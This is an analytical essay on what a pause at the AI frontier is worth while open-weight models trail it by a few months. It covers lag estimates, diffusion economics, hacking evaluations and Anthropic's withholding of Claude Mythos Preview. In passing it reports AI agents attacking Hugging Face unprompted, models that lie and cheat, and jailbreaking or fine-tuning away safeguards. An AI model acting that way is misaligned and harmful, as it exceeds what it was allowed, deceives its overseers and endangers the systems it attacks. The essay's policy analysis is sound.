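# What a delay at the AI frontier is worth while open-weight models keep improving

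## What a delay can buy, and how to count it when capability is spreading

The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. A handful of companies, most of them American, build these systems. *Open-weight* models are only months behind. Their developers publish the trained parameters (the weights) so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average lag of about seven months between American models and Chinese ones, many of them open-weight.

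In 2026, the idea of deliberately slowing the frontier moved from open letters into company policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. *Frontier restraint* is any deliberate slowing at the frontier. Its advocates want the time for safety research, defences and public institutions.

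The rest of the field keeps moving during a delay at the frontier. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites Nikkei's count of 16 models from ten leading Chinese companies in September 2026, the month Amodei's essay appeared, and adds at least ten to twelve new or updated models from the large American developers. How much is a delay worth if open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released, keep improving in the meantime?

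Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, because current models lie, cheat and break into things, and researchers can study those failures directly. Calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense to him because researchers could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones available then; he compares trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His claim is about what the leading developers would do with their own models. We still have to calculate how much of that extra time would remain given everyone else's progress.

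### Lag, and the two dates that matter

A company that serves a model from its own computers can monitor how people use it, add safeguards, and cut off customers. It loses these controls over the model once it publishes the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody can recall a released model, and that users can bypass its safeguards by fine-tuning (a little more training) or jailbreaking (prompts that defeat its refusals).

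*First arrival* is the date a dangerous capability first exists anywhere, even if only in a model its developer has shown to no one. *Public arrival* is the date it first exists in an open-weight model. The *lag* is the time between them.

Capability spreads from the frontier to followers by several routes, together called *diffusion*. Training gets cheaper, and someone may steal the weights. A follower can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called *distillation*. In a July 2026 statement of its position on open-weight models, Anthropic says distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. ChinaTalk prefers the broader term *drafting*, from cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. A follower who drafts learns which methods work before paying to test them, and buys the same training data a few months later for much less. The lag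 depends partly on having a leader to follow, so a halt at the frontier would change the lag too.

### What exactly a developer slows

Restraint on training postpones the next model. Restraint on research use temporarily keeps a developer from using its new model to build a better one, and the usual proposal is a *waiting period* of fixed length. Restraint on release keeps the model from outsiders but lets training and research continue.

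Anthropic was doing all of these by the end of November 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile piece in the Tech Trenches newsletter, lists them together. The company had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, and it was withholding some newer models from general release until its misuse filters improved. The newsletter complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so outsiders can't confirm that the run was delayed.

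The length of a restraint is a poor guide to the delay it produces. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated the effects of both of Anthropic's measures using the forecasting model of his organisation, the AI Futures Project. The six-week pretraining delay pushed dangerous capabilities back by a median of two or three days, because other research continued (Lifland suspects the true number is a little higher). The 14-day waiting period, if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The model's uncertainty is wide, so the exact values deserve little weight. It is more believable that a short delay applied at every step can matter more than a longer one applied once to a single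 input.

ChinaTalk does not count holding back model releases as pacing, because capabilities at the frontier still grow as fast as before. Holding back releases affects the followers, who have fewer new models to learn from.

In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Avi Parrack (2026) defines *pacing* as running frontier research below its maximum speed while AI deployment continues. Most current proposals call for pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

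### Toner's argument for using the gap

The clearest account of why the lag has value is Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology when she wrote it. She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into the models. She accepts most of their premises, including that AI may soon make mass-casualty attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society is not ready. But she rejects the conclusion that only a strict and lasting nonproliferation regime can help.

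Her reason is that the cost of building the world's best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls fast once somebody has reached it. A policy aimed at the frontier can therefore concentrate on a few enormous computing clusters, but one aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid, has to cover more and cheaper machines every year. She writes that a capability often goes from needing a world-class cluster to needing only a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to monitor anyone who owned a large enough field.

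So she proposes to treat the gap as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Her examples of how to use it include training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, and detecting outbreaks sooner. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers the list as a sketch.

Modest friction, such as the existing habit of keeping frontier models private for a while, lengthens the buffer by delaying public arrival. Better forecasting also lengthens it by letting preparation begin sooner, even before first arrival. Toner thought the forecast for one hazard, models that help novices make known pathogens, was already clear enough that work on it should start at once.

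Toner also says that her argument does not cover loss of control, the risk that AI systems themselves act against human interests, which is a large omission. Societies have long experience adapting to dangerous tools in the hands of bad people but none adapting to machines more capable than humans, and Toner is much less hopeful that adaptation would work there. The buffer begins only when the model exists, so it offers little protection against a model that is dangerous as soon as it exists.

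Even for misuse, Helen Toner does not promise that a delay will succeed. Several threats might arrive within a few years, or somebody might find a technique that turns models already in circulation into far better hackers, making that capability public without any new release. Attackers also tend to move faster than defenders. In a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Toner contrasted a teenager in a basement, who can use a new model almost at once, with the thousands of American infrastructure operators that have very old code. She guessed that there would be a dangerous transition even if AI favours defenders in the long run.

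### Why capability spreads while the leaders pull ahead

Toner's two trends have a common cause, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give it a simple formal treatment. Let *i* be the money that a developer spends on computing power for training. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms turn the operations into performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Put together,

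*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)) = *f*꜀(*i*),

where *f*꜀ is what they call compute investment efficiency. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so *f*꜀ rises over time for every *i*.

That rise has two consequences. It takes less money to reach a given level of performance (the *access effect*), and a given amount of money buys better performance (the *performance effect*). The same improvement that lets a small company match last year's best model also lets the largest company surpass it.

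The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance can fall quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues attribute such falls to AI chips, whose performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and to better algorithms, which halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost roughly every six and a half months, or cut it about 160-fold over four years, close to the 200-fold drop in the ImageNet price.

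The largest spenders therefore reach a dangerous capability first, then well-funded followers, and finally small groups or individuals, by which time the leaders have advanced further. Pilz and colleagues call the interval before the capability reaches malicious or careless people the "critical period", which is close to Toner's buffer. They warn that developers who do not test thoroughly may not notice what their model can do, in which case part of the period passes before anybody begins to prepare.

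The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that improvements reach everyone equally, and that developers can use only what they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues say that none of these assumptions is quite true. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep their best methods secret, which widens the gap. The gap can close overnight if a leader's weights are stolen or published.

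The leaders' advantage matters for defence because a stronger model may find a software vulnerability before someone exploits it with a weaker one. But that advantage will not always be enough, since even a very capable protein model might fail to find an antidote to a toxin that somebody designed with a slightly worse model.

A deliberate halt by the leading developers limits the performance effect, much as a natural ceiling on a task does. In reading handwritten digits, for example, the leaders stop improving at the ceiling, and cheaper training lets everyone else catch up. Pilz and colleagues note that the gap could narrow if leading developers put safety ahead of capability, and that a coordinated pause probably works only while few actors have the capability in question. During a long pause, the access effect keeps increasing the number of actors who have it.

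### Where the hazard stands when the restraint begins

The value of slowing down AI depends on the hazard, because dangerous capabilities differ in how far they are from the frontier. One such capability is guiding a novice through an attack on a power grid.

Suppose open-weight models already have the dangerous capability. Both arrival dates are then in the past, and restraint at the frontier can't change them. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) offers the reassurance that people could keep using today's systems exactly as before during a halt, but this also applies to people with bad intentions. The useful response now is *hardening*, which means making the target more difficult to attack, for example by patching the grid's software. A frontier halt could set this work back if it denies defenders a better tool. It could also compete with hardening for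 attention. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on keeping models from bad actors may draw money and political effort away from upgrading infrastructure. That objection is strongest in this case, because there is no longer a capability to withhold.

Now suppose that only a frontier model can do it, so the buffer has started. Halting the next training run does little about this hazard, because the model that others would steal or imitate already exists. Limiting release does more, because it keeps the weights private, gives distillers less to train on, and can let chosen defenders use the model early. How long the buffer lasts then depends on security and on how quickly followers can reach the same level unaided.

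When no model yet has a dangerous capability, developers can postpone its first arrival by limiting training or research use, but not by limiting release. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. The swarm itself would be the attacker, so the date to postpone is first arrival, even if that happens inside a developer's own data centre. Public arrival usually matters more for a hazard that needs a human criminal. A halt by the leading developers delays either date only until their followers reach the capability themselves.

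### A worked illustration

In this illustration, which is not a forecast, open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 months, the hazard lies 6 months beyond the present frontier, and the leading developers halt for 12 months, starting now. Capability is measured in months of progress at the frontier's pace before the halt.

Without the halt, the frontier reaches the hazard in month 6 and open-weight models reach it in month 12. The buffer is 6 months.

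With the halt, the leaders make no progress until month 12, then resume at their old speed and reach the hazard in month 18. Open-weight developers reach the level at which the leaders stopped in month 6. If they stop there too, because they have nobody left to follow, they resume only when the leaders do and trail them by 6 months as before, so public arrival comes in month 24. The halt delays both dates by a year and leaves the buffer at 6 months.

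But suppose the followers catch up by month 6 and then continue at half the old frontier speed. The remaining 6 months of progress take them 12 months, so they arrive in month 18, at the same time as the leaders. The halt delays first arrival by 12 months but public arrival by only 6, and the buffer shrinks from 6 months to zero.

| Case | First arrival (month) | Public arrival (month) | Buffer (months) |
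|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Halt; followers stop at the halted level | 18 | 24 | 6 |
| Halt; followers continue at two-fifths speed | 18 | 21 | 3 |
| Halt; followers continue at half speed | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Halt; followers continue at full speed | 12 | 12 | 0 |

If the followers keep their full speed, the hazard appears first in an open-weight model, in the month the leaders resume work. It reaches the public no later than it would have without the halt. Its first appearance anywhere is still 6 months later, which has some value for alignment researchers, though the first developers to build a hazardous system are now ones who took no part in the halt. The value of the delay depends almost entirely on how fast the followers move without a leader, which is disputed.

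### The test

The test of any proposed delay is whether the protective work finishes before the relevant arrival date. In the half-speed case, the answers vary more than the phrase "buying time" suggests.

A hardening programme that starts now and takes 15 months would finish three months after public arrival in month 12. The halt moves public arrival to month 18, so the programme finishes three months before it, and the halt is worth a great deal. A 9-month programme would be ready in time without the halt. A 20-month programme would be late even with the halt, although it may have done some good by month 18.

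Some work cannot begin until the dangerous model exists. Suppose defenders need four months with the new model to find the holes it could exploit. Without the halt, they start in month 6 and finish in month 10, two months before the public gets the capability. With the halt, they start in month 18, the same day as everyone else, and finish four months too late, in month 22. The halt does harm here unless a weaker model can do part of the work beforehand.

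Amodei and Lifland both advocate slowing down, and both ask whether alignment work can finish before first arrival. They differ mainly over how long the work takes. Amodei thinks a year or two of it could remove much of the danger, so a modest delay would pass the test. Lifland thinks researchers need many years to learn, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments seek an international agreement.

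## How far open-weight models trailed the frontier in 2025 and 2026

The worked illustration assumed that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 months. Published estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from about 2 to 10 months, mostly because they compare different things.

### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put R1 about 12 points behind on a scale that gives the best model of the period 100. Meta's Llama 2, the first open model to approach the frontier, was 36 points behind in 2023. According to the study, a revised R1 closed the gap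 in May 2025, but nobody did economically valuable work with the original.

Several Chinese developers then led the open-weight field in turn. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Three stronger models came out in April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro 54 points each on a general index and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52, against 60 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed in June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the best open-weight model yet, about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

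Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai wanted time to test and strengthen its controls, and to let chosen security partners use the model first.

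Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 at about the same time. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compares such releases with closed models on a fixed index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in his ranking of 3 December, with 337 points against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

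### Why the estimates differ

Most estimates use roughly the same method. Someone scores an open-weight model, finds an earlier closed model that scored about as well, and counts the time between the two releases. The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute uses its own hacking tests in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

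| Source | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general index | To October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general index | January to May 2026 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk | Chinese and American models | Long-run average | About 7 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
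| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, hacking | April to June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects / hacking only | June 2026 | 6 / 4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Time to pass Claude Opus 4.5 / GPT-5.2 | To June 2026 | 4.8 / 6 months |
| HeadTopics, on Raschka | Open-weight models on their release days, general index | May 2024 to December 2026 | 2–6 months |

Epoch's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, but that change is too small to show that the gap is widening. Epoch scores Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. That 11-point range is wider than the average eight-point gap between open models and the frontier.

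Eight points also looks like more than four months' progress, since it is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The time lag is measured from the release of a closed model at the same level, while the gap in points is measured from the current leader. In June, for example, GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 was already nine points above it (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). So a four-month lag doesn't mean that an open model will match today's best model in four months.

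Measuring the lag on the day an open model is released also captures the gap at its smallest. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. It was still the leading open model on 3 December, when Fable 5.1 was 93 days old. Someone preparing a defence needs to know how long the best closed model will go unmatched, but nobody can measure that until an open model matches it.

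The seven-month figure for China is harder to reconcile with Epoch's four-month figure for open-weight models. The Chinese lag may have been longer in earlier years, when some leading open models were American, including Meta's Llama 3.1, which Raschka puts only 71 days behind. It could not have been longer in 2026 on the same index, because the leading open models were then Chinese, and China's best model is at least as good as its best open one. The seven-month figure must come from an earlier period or another way of counting. It should not be added to the open-weight lag or used to forecast it.

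All of these counts start when a closed model goes on sale, which can be months after first arrival. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it released Fable 114 days later. Adding a hold of that length to a four-month public lag would put nearly eight months between first and public arrival. Only people who know what the unreleased model can do can use the first 114 days.

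Open-weight developers probably also look closer to the frontier than they are because they release their models sooner after finishing them. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Nathan Lambert guesses that Z.ai releases a finished model within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and he thinks this is the most likely main reason that Chinese developers stay near the public frontier. This difference doesn't explain why they would be catching up faster, since OpenAI held GPT-4 back before release for longer than Anthropic seems to have held back Mythos.

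### Good scores and dangerous abilities

Public benchmarks tend to understate how far open-weight models trail the frontier. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 87. On a private test of translating programs between languages, which no developer could have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Opus 4.8 scored 61. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may beat Fable 5 on their combined score, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. Their firm later found a wide gap on professional tasks in finance, law and other fields. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12% of the tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4% and GLM-5.3 2.7%, though some of the difference is because Opus 5.5 is the newest of the three. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match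 the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in November so that developers could not train on most of it.

An average across general abilities can also hide how far open-weight models trail in the ability that matters. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a decade's experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network, where they had to carry out a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got no further in that test than Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer such networks than short tasks.

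A model's dangerous abilities can lag far behind its general ones. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a general index, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it well behind the leading American models at hacking. The testers gave it 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it in 20 cases on average.

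Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as 6–7 months behind the frontier on Epoch's own index of hacking ability. Z.ai's figures suggest almost no lag, with a reported score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, which is above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch's estimate is more trustworthy because it comes from an outsider and combines several tests. If Epoch counted from the August release, GLM-5.3 was about where the closed frontier had been in January or February, before AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

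None of these figures measures how much an open model helps someone make a biological weapon. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answers more sensitive biological questions than American models do, but it did not check whether the answers were correct.

The evidence that open models stay within a year of the public frontier is much better than the evidence that they are closing in on it. Cloutier and colleagues think the lag is shrinking. They divide recent history into three eras and find that open models caught up with the first strong closed model of each era in about half the time it had taken in the era before. Catching up took 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the present era of agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, it took 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5. But three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and by the time an open model passed the first leader, newer closed models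 had moved well ahead. AISI's range narrowed over the same period, but Epoch's general index shows no narrowing, and Epoch's October estimate for hacking is near the top of AISI's summer range.

### A published model keeps improving

A lag reflects how good a model was when someone tested it, but anyone who has the weights can improve the model later. Z.ai gave the clearest example. GLM-5.3 is the same base model as GLM-5.2 with more *post-training*, the stage in which a developer has a model practise tasks and rewards success. If Z.ai's scores are right, that alone moved the model within about two months from roughly the level of Opus 4.6 in hacking to well past Kimi K3 on many benchmarks. Other groups could have started from the same public weights, but they would have needed Z.ai's skill, its practice tasks and a lot of computing. The example therefore shows what was possible for a strong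 company more than for a hobbyist.

Better software around a model can raise its scores without further training. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 36.8 unaided on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, almost 20 points below Claude Opus 5. With web search and code execution, it scored 63.9, slightly above Opus 5 with the same kinds of tools.

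Users can also spend more on computing while the model runs, or try again. Kimi K3 completed the simulated company attack in one of ten attempts, but an attacker may need only one success. AISI estimated that a full attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Retrying is riskier in a real attack, because a failed attempt may alert the target. Nobody was defending the simulated network.

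Safeguards do little to limit such gains once the weights are public, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3. Such modification or use could make a hazard public without a new release, as Toner warned, and a halt at the frontier would not prevent that.

No one can undo the release of an open-weight model. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). Many of those must be repeats, but one surviving copy is enough to put a model back into circulation, so a government that regrets a release can only try to prevent later ones.

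### Who can run the largest models

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a 1.56-terabyte download, and running it takes a server with about eight Nvidia data-centre processors, according to CafeF. Almost no one's home computer can run it, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group can rent the hardware. Most other people will use the model through a hosting company, which can watch for abuse if it chooses to.

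This barrier gets lower with time. GLM-5.3 has little more than a quarter of Kimi K3's parameters and outscores it on many tests. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, organisations with servers get a dangerous capability after a few months, and individuals with a gaming computer get it perhaps half a year later. There would then be more time to prepare defences against lone amateurs than the headline lag suggests. But Epoch measured this on benchmarks, before the recent trillion-parameter releases, so defenders should not rely on the extra time.

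DeepSeek charges about $0.60 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, according to OhmyNews, while GPT-5.2 costs $14. An attacker who needs thousands of attempts will care more about that price difference than about a few points on a performance index.

### When a few months is long enough

A lag this short may seem useless for safety. Lambert writes that Z.ai's precautions for GLM-5.3 barely matter, because another open model will spread the capability if GLM-5.3 doesn't. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

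They are right about the hospital. Replacing old medical equipment and the software tied to it takes years, so neither four months nor eight will be enough. The hospital could still use the lag to decide what to protect first.

Other defences take days or weeks. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Maintainers who receive such a report from a closed model can often write a fix well before an open model finds the same flaw. A four-month lag is useful for this work, and even Z.ai's two weeks could be enough for the most urgent repairs.

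However, security fixes can also help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks for about $1,000 each from security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet shipped to users. The makers can quickly shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it. That doesn't help a hospital that installs updates a year late, because attackers can now use every published fix to find its weak points at low cost. Finding flaws sooner may therefore expose organizations that update slowly, even though it protects those that update quickly.

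Capable open-weight models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safeguards stopped American frontier models from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. If nobody had published a capable open model by then, Hugging Face would have had a worse tool.

### A lag behind a moving leader

Every estimate here comes from a period in which the leaders never stopped advancing. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Followers could trail the leader by the same four months whether they depend on it or make the same progress independently, so we can't tell from the lag alone which row of the worked illustration applies.

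The figures also depend on developers continuing to release weights. Alibaba said in August 2026 that it would release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its top line of models, but in November it offered the successor, Qwen4-Max Preview, only by subscription and announced no plan to release its weights. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe a Chinese government proposal that would require companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. They think the alarm about it was overblown because the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology. If China withdrew that exemption, open-weight releases could be delayed by much more than a few months, even while Chinese companies kept advancing in private.

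## Withholding Claude Mythos Preview while software was patched

GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is the best-known earlier case of a developer holding back a language model. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a small version at once and larger ones in stages, and released the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. Two graduate students at Brown University had already published their own model of the same size in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The blogger thezvi remarks in *Claude Mythos* that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that the caution was reasonable because OpenAI did not know this at the time.

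### From February to June 2026

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from customers because of its results in hacking tests, although the company's formal safety policy did not require this. In the tests, the model found flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers did not know about, and it wrote working attacks on them (*exploits*) without human help. According to the system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's tests and risks, staff began to use an early version widely on 24 February, after spending 24 hours checking that it was unlikely to damage the company's own systems.

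On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and a programme for using it in cyber defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, that would use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Many partners had already had the model for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

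Anthropic let in about 150 more organisations on 2 June, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later, it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, on general sale and gave its vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Swift (2026) explains in *The moats are still shallow but the stakes are much higher* that Fable 5 comes with classifiers, programs that block hacking and biology requests that could serve attack as well as defence, while Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions. Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale.

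Anthropic's documents therefore confirm that it held the model back from February to June. The hold lasted 105 days from the start of internal use, or about three and a half months rather than the four that news reports give. The public knew about the model for only the last nine weeks.

According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei wrote on X in October that the wait had probably lost Anthropic a good part of a lead of several months. He did not put a figure on the loss in months or money. The announcement also helped Anthropic commercially by making it look far ahead, and Marcus points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company's valuation leapt afterwards. Amodei meant a lead in products on sale. Anthropic held back only the release, so its staff could keep using Mythos in their own work, and the wait did not delay the model's first arrival.

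### How far ahead Mythos was

Anthropic's lead over its American competitors was short. In the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack, which no earlier model had completed, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. At the start of May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 2 of 10, and concluded that the promised head start for defenders was disappearing faster than expected. In later tests, Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the difference between 3 and 2 is not meaningful, and the rise from 3 to 6 could be partly luck.

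OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos. OpenAI reserved a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for defenders in a programme called Daybreak, which Anti-Abuse (2026) compares to Glasswing. Anthropic controlled only its own model, and within weeks of its announcement customers could buy a competitor's model that did about as well in the government's test.

Sceptics conclude that Mythos was never that dangerous. In its review of the public evidence, Epoch AI mentions the argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. Marcus says much the same about the release in June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

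The lack of a disaster is weak evidence, since partners had already fixed some of the worst flaws, safeguards blocked some requests, and intruders can stay hidden for months. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides better evidence on the other side. It found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

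### From a flaw to an installed patch

After a software flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real and report it privately to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers then write and publish a correction, called a *patch*, which protects users only once they install it. In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, report and patch flaws, and no longer by finding them.

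The best figures are for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects and keeps a public count of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the number of flaws that Anthropic had reported and the number that maintainers had patched by May. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026) and include flaws that its other models found.

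| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws by November and judged 94% of them real. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos and accepted one as a vulnerability.

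By November Anthropic had reported 1,862 of the 6,009 flaws that the firms had confirmed, and had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without outside review. More than 4,000 confirmed flaws were apparently still waiting to be reported. VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, worries about how many of those flaws attackers will find and exploit first. Honest researchers can find them too. Of the flaws that Garrity checked, maintainers had patched 18 before Anthropic reported them.

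Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, but by 22 May maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. The average presumably leaves out flaws not yet patched. Some maintainers had so much work that they asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

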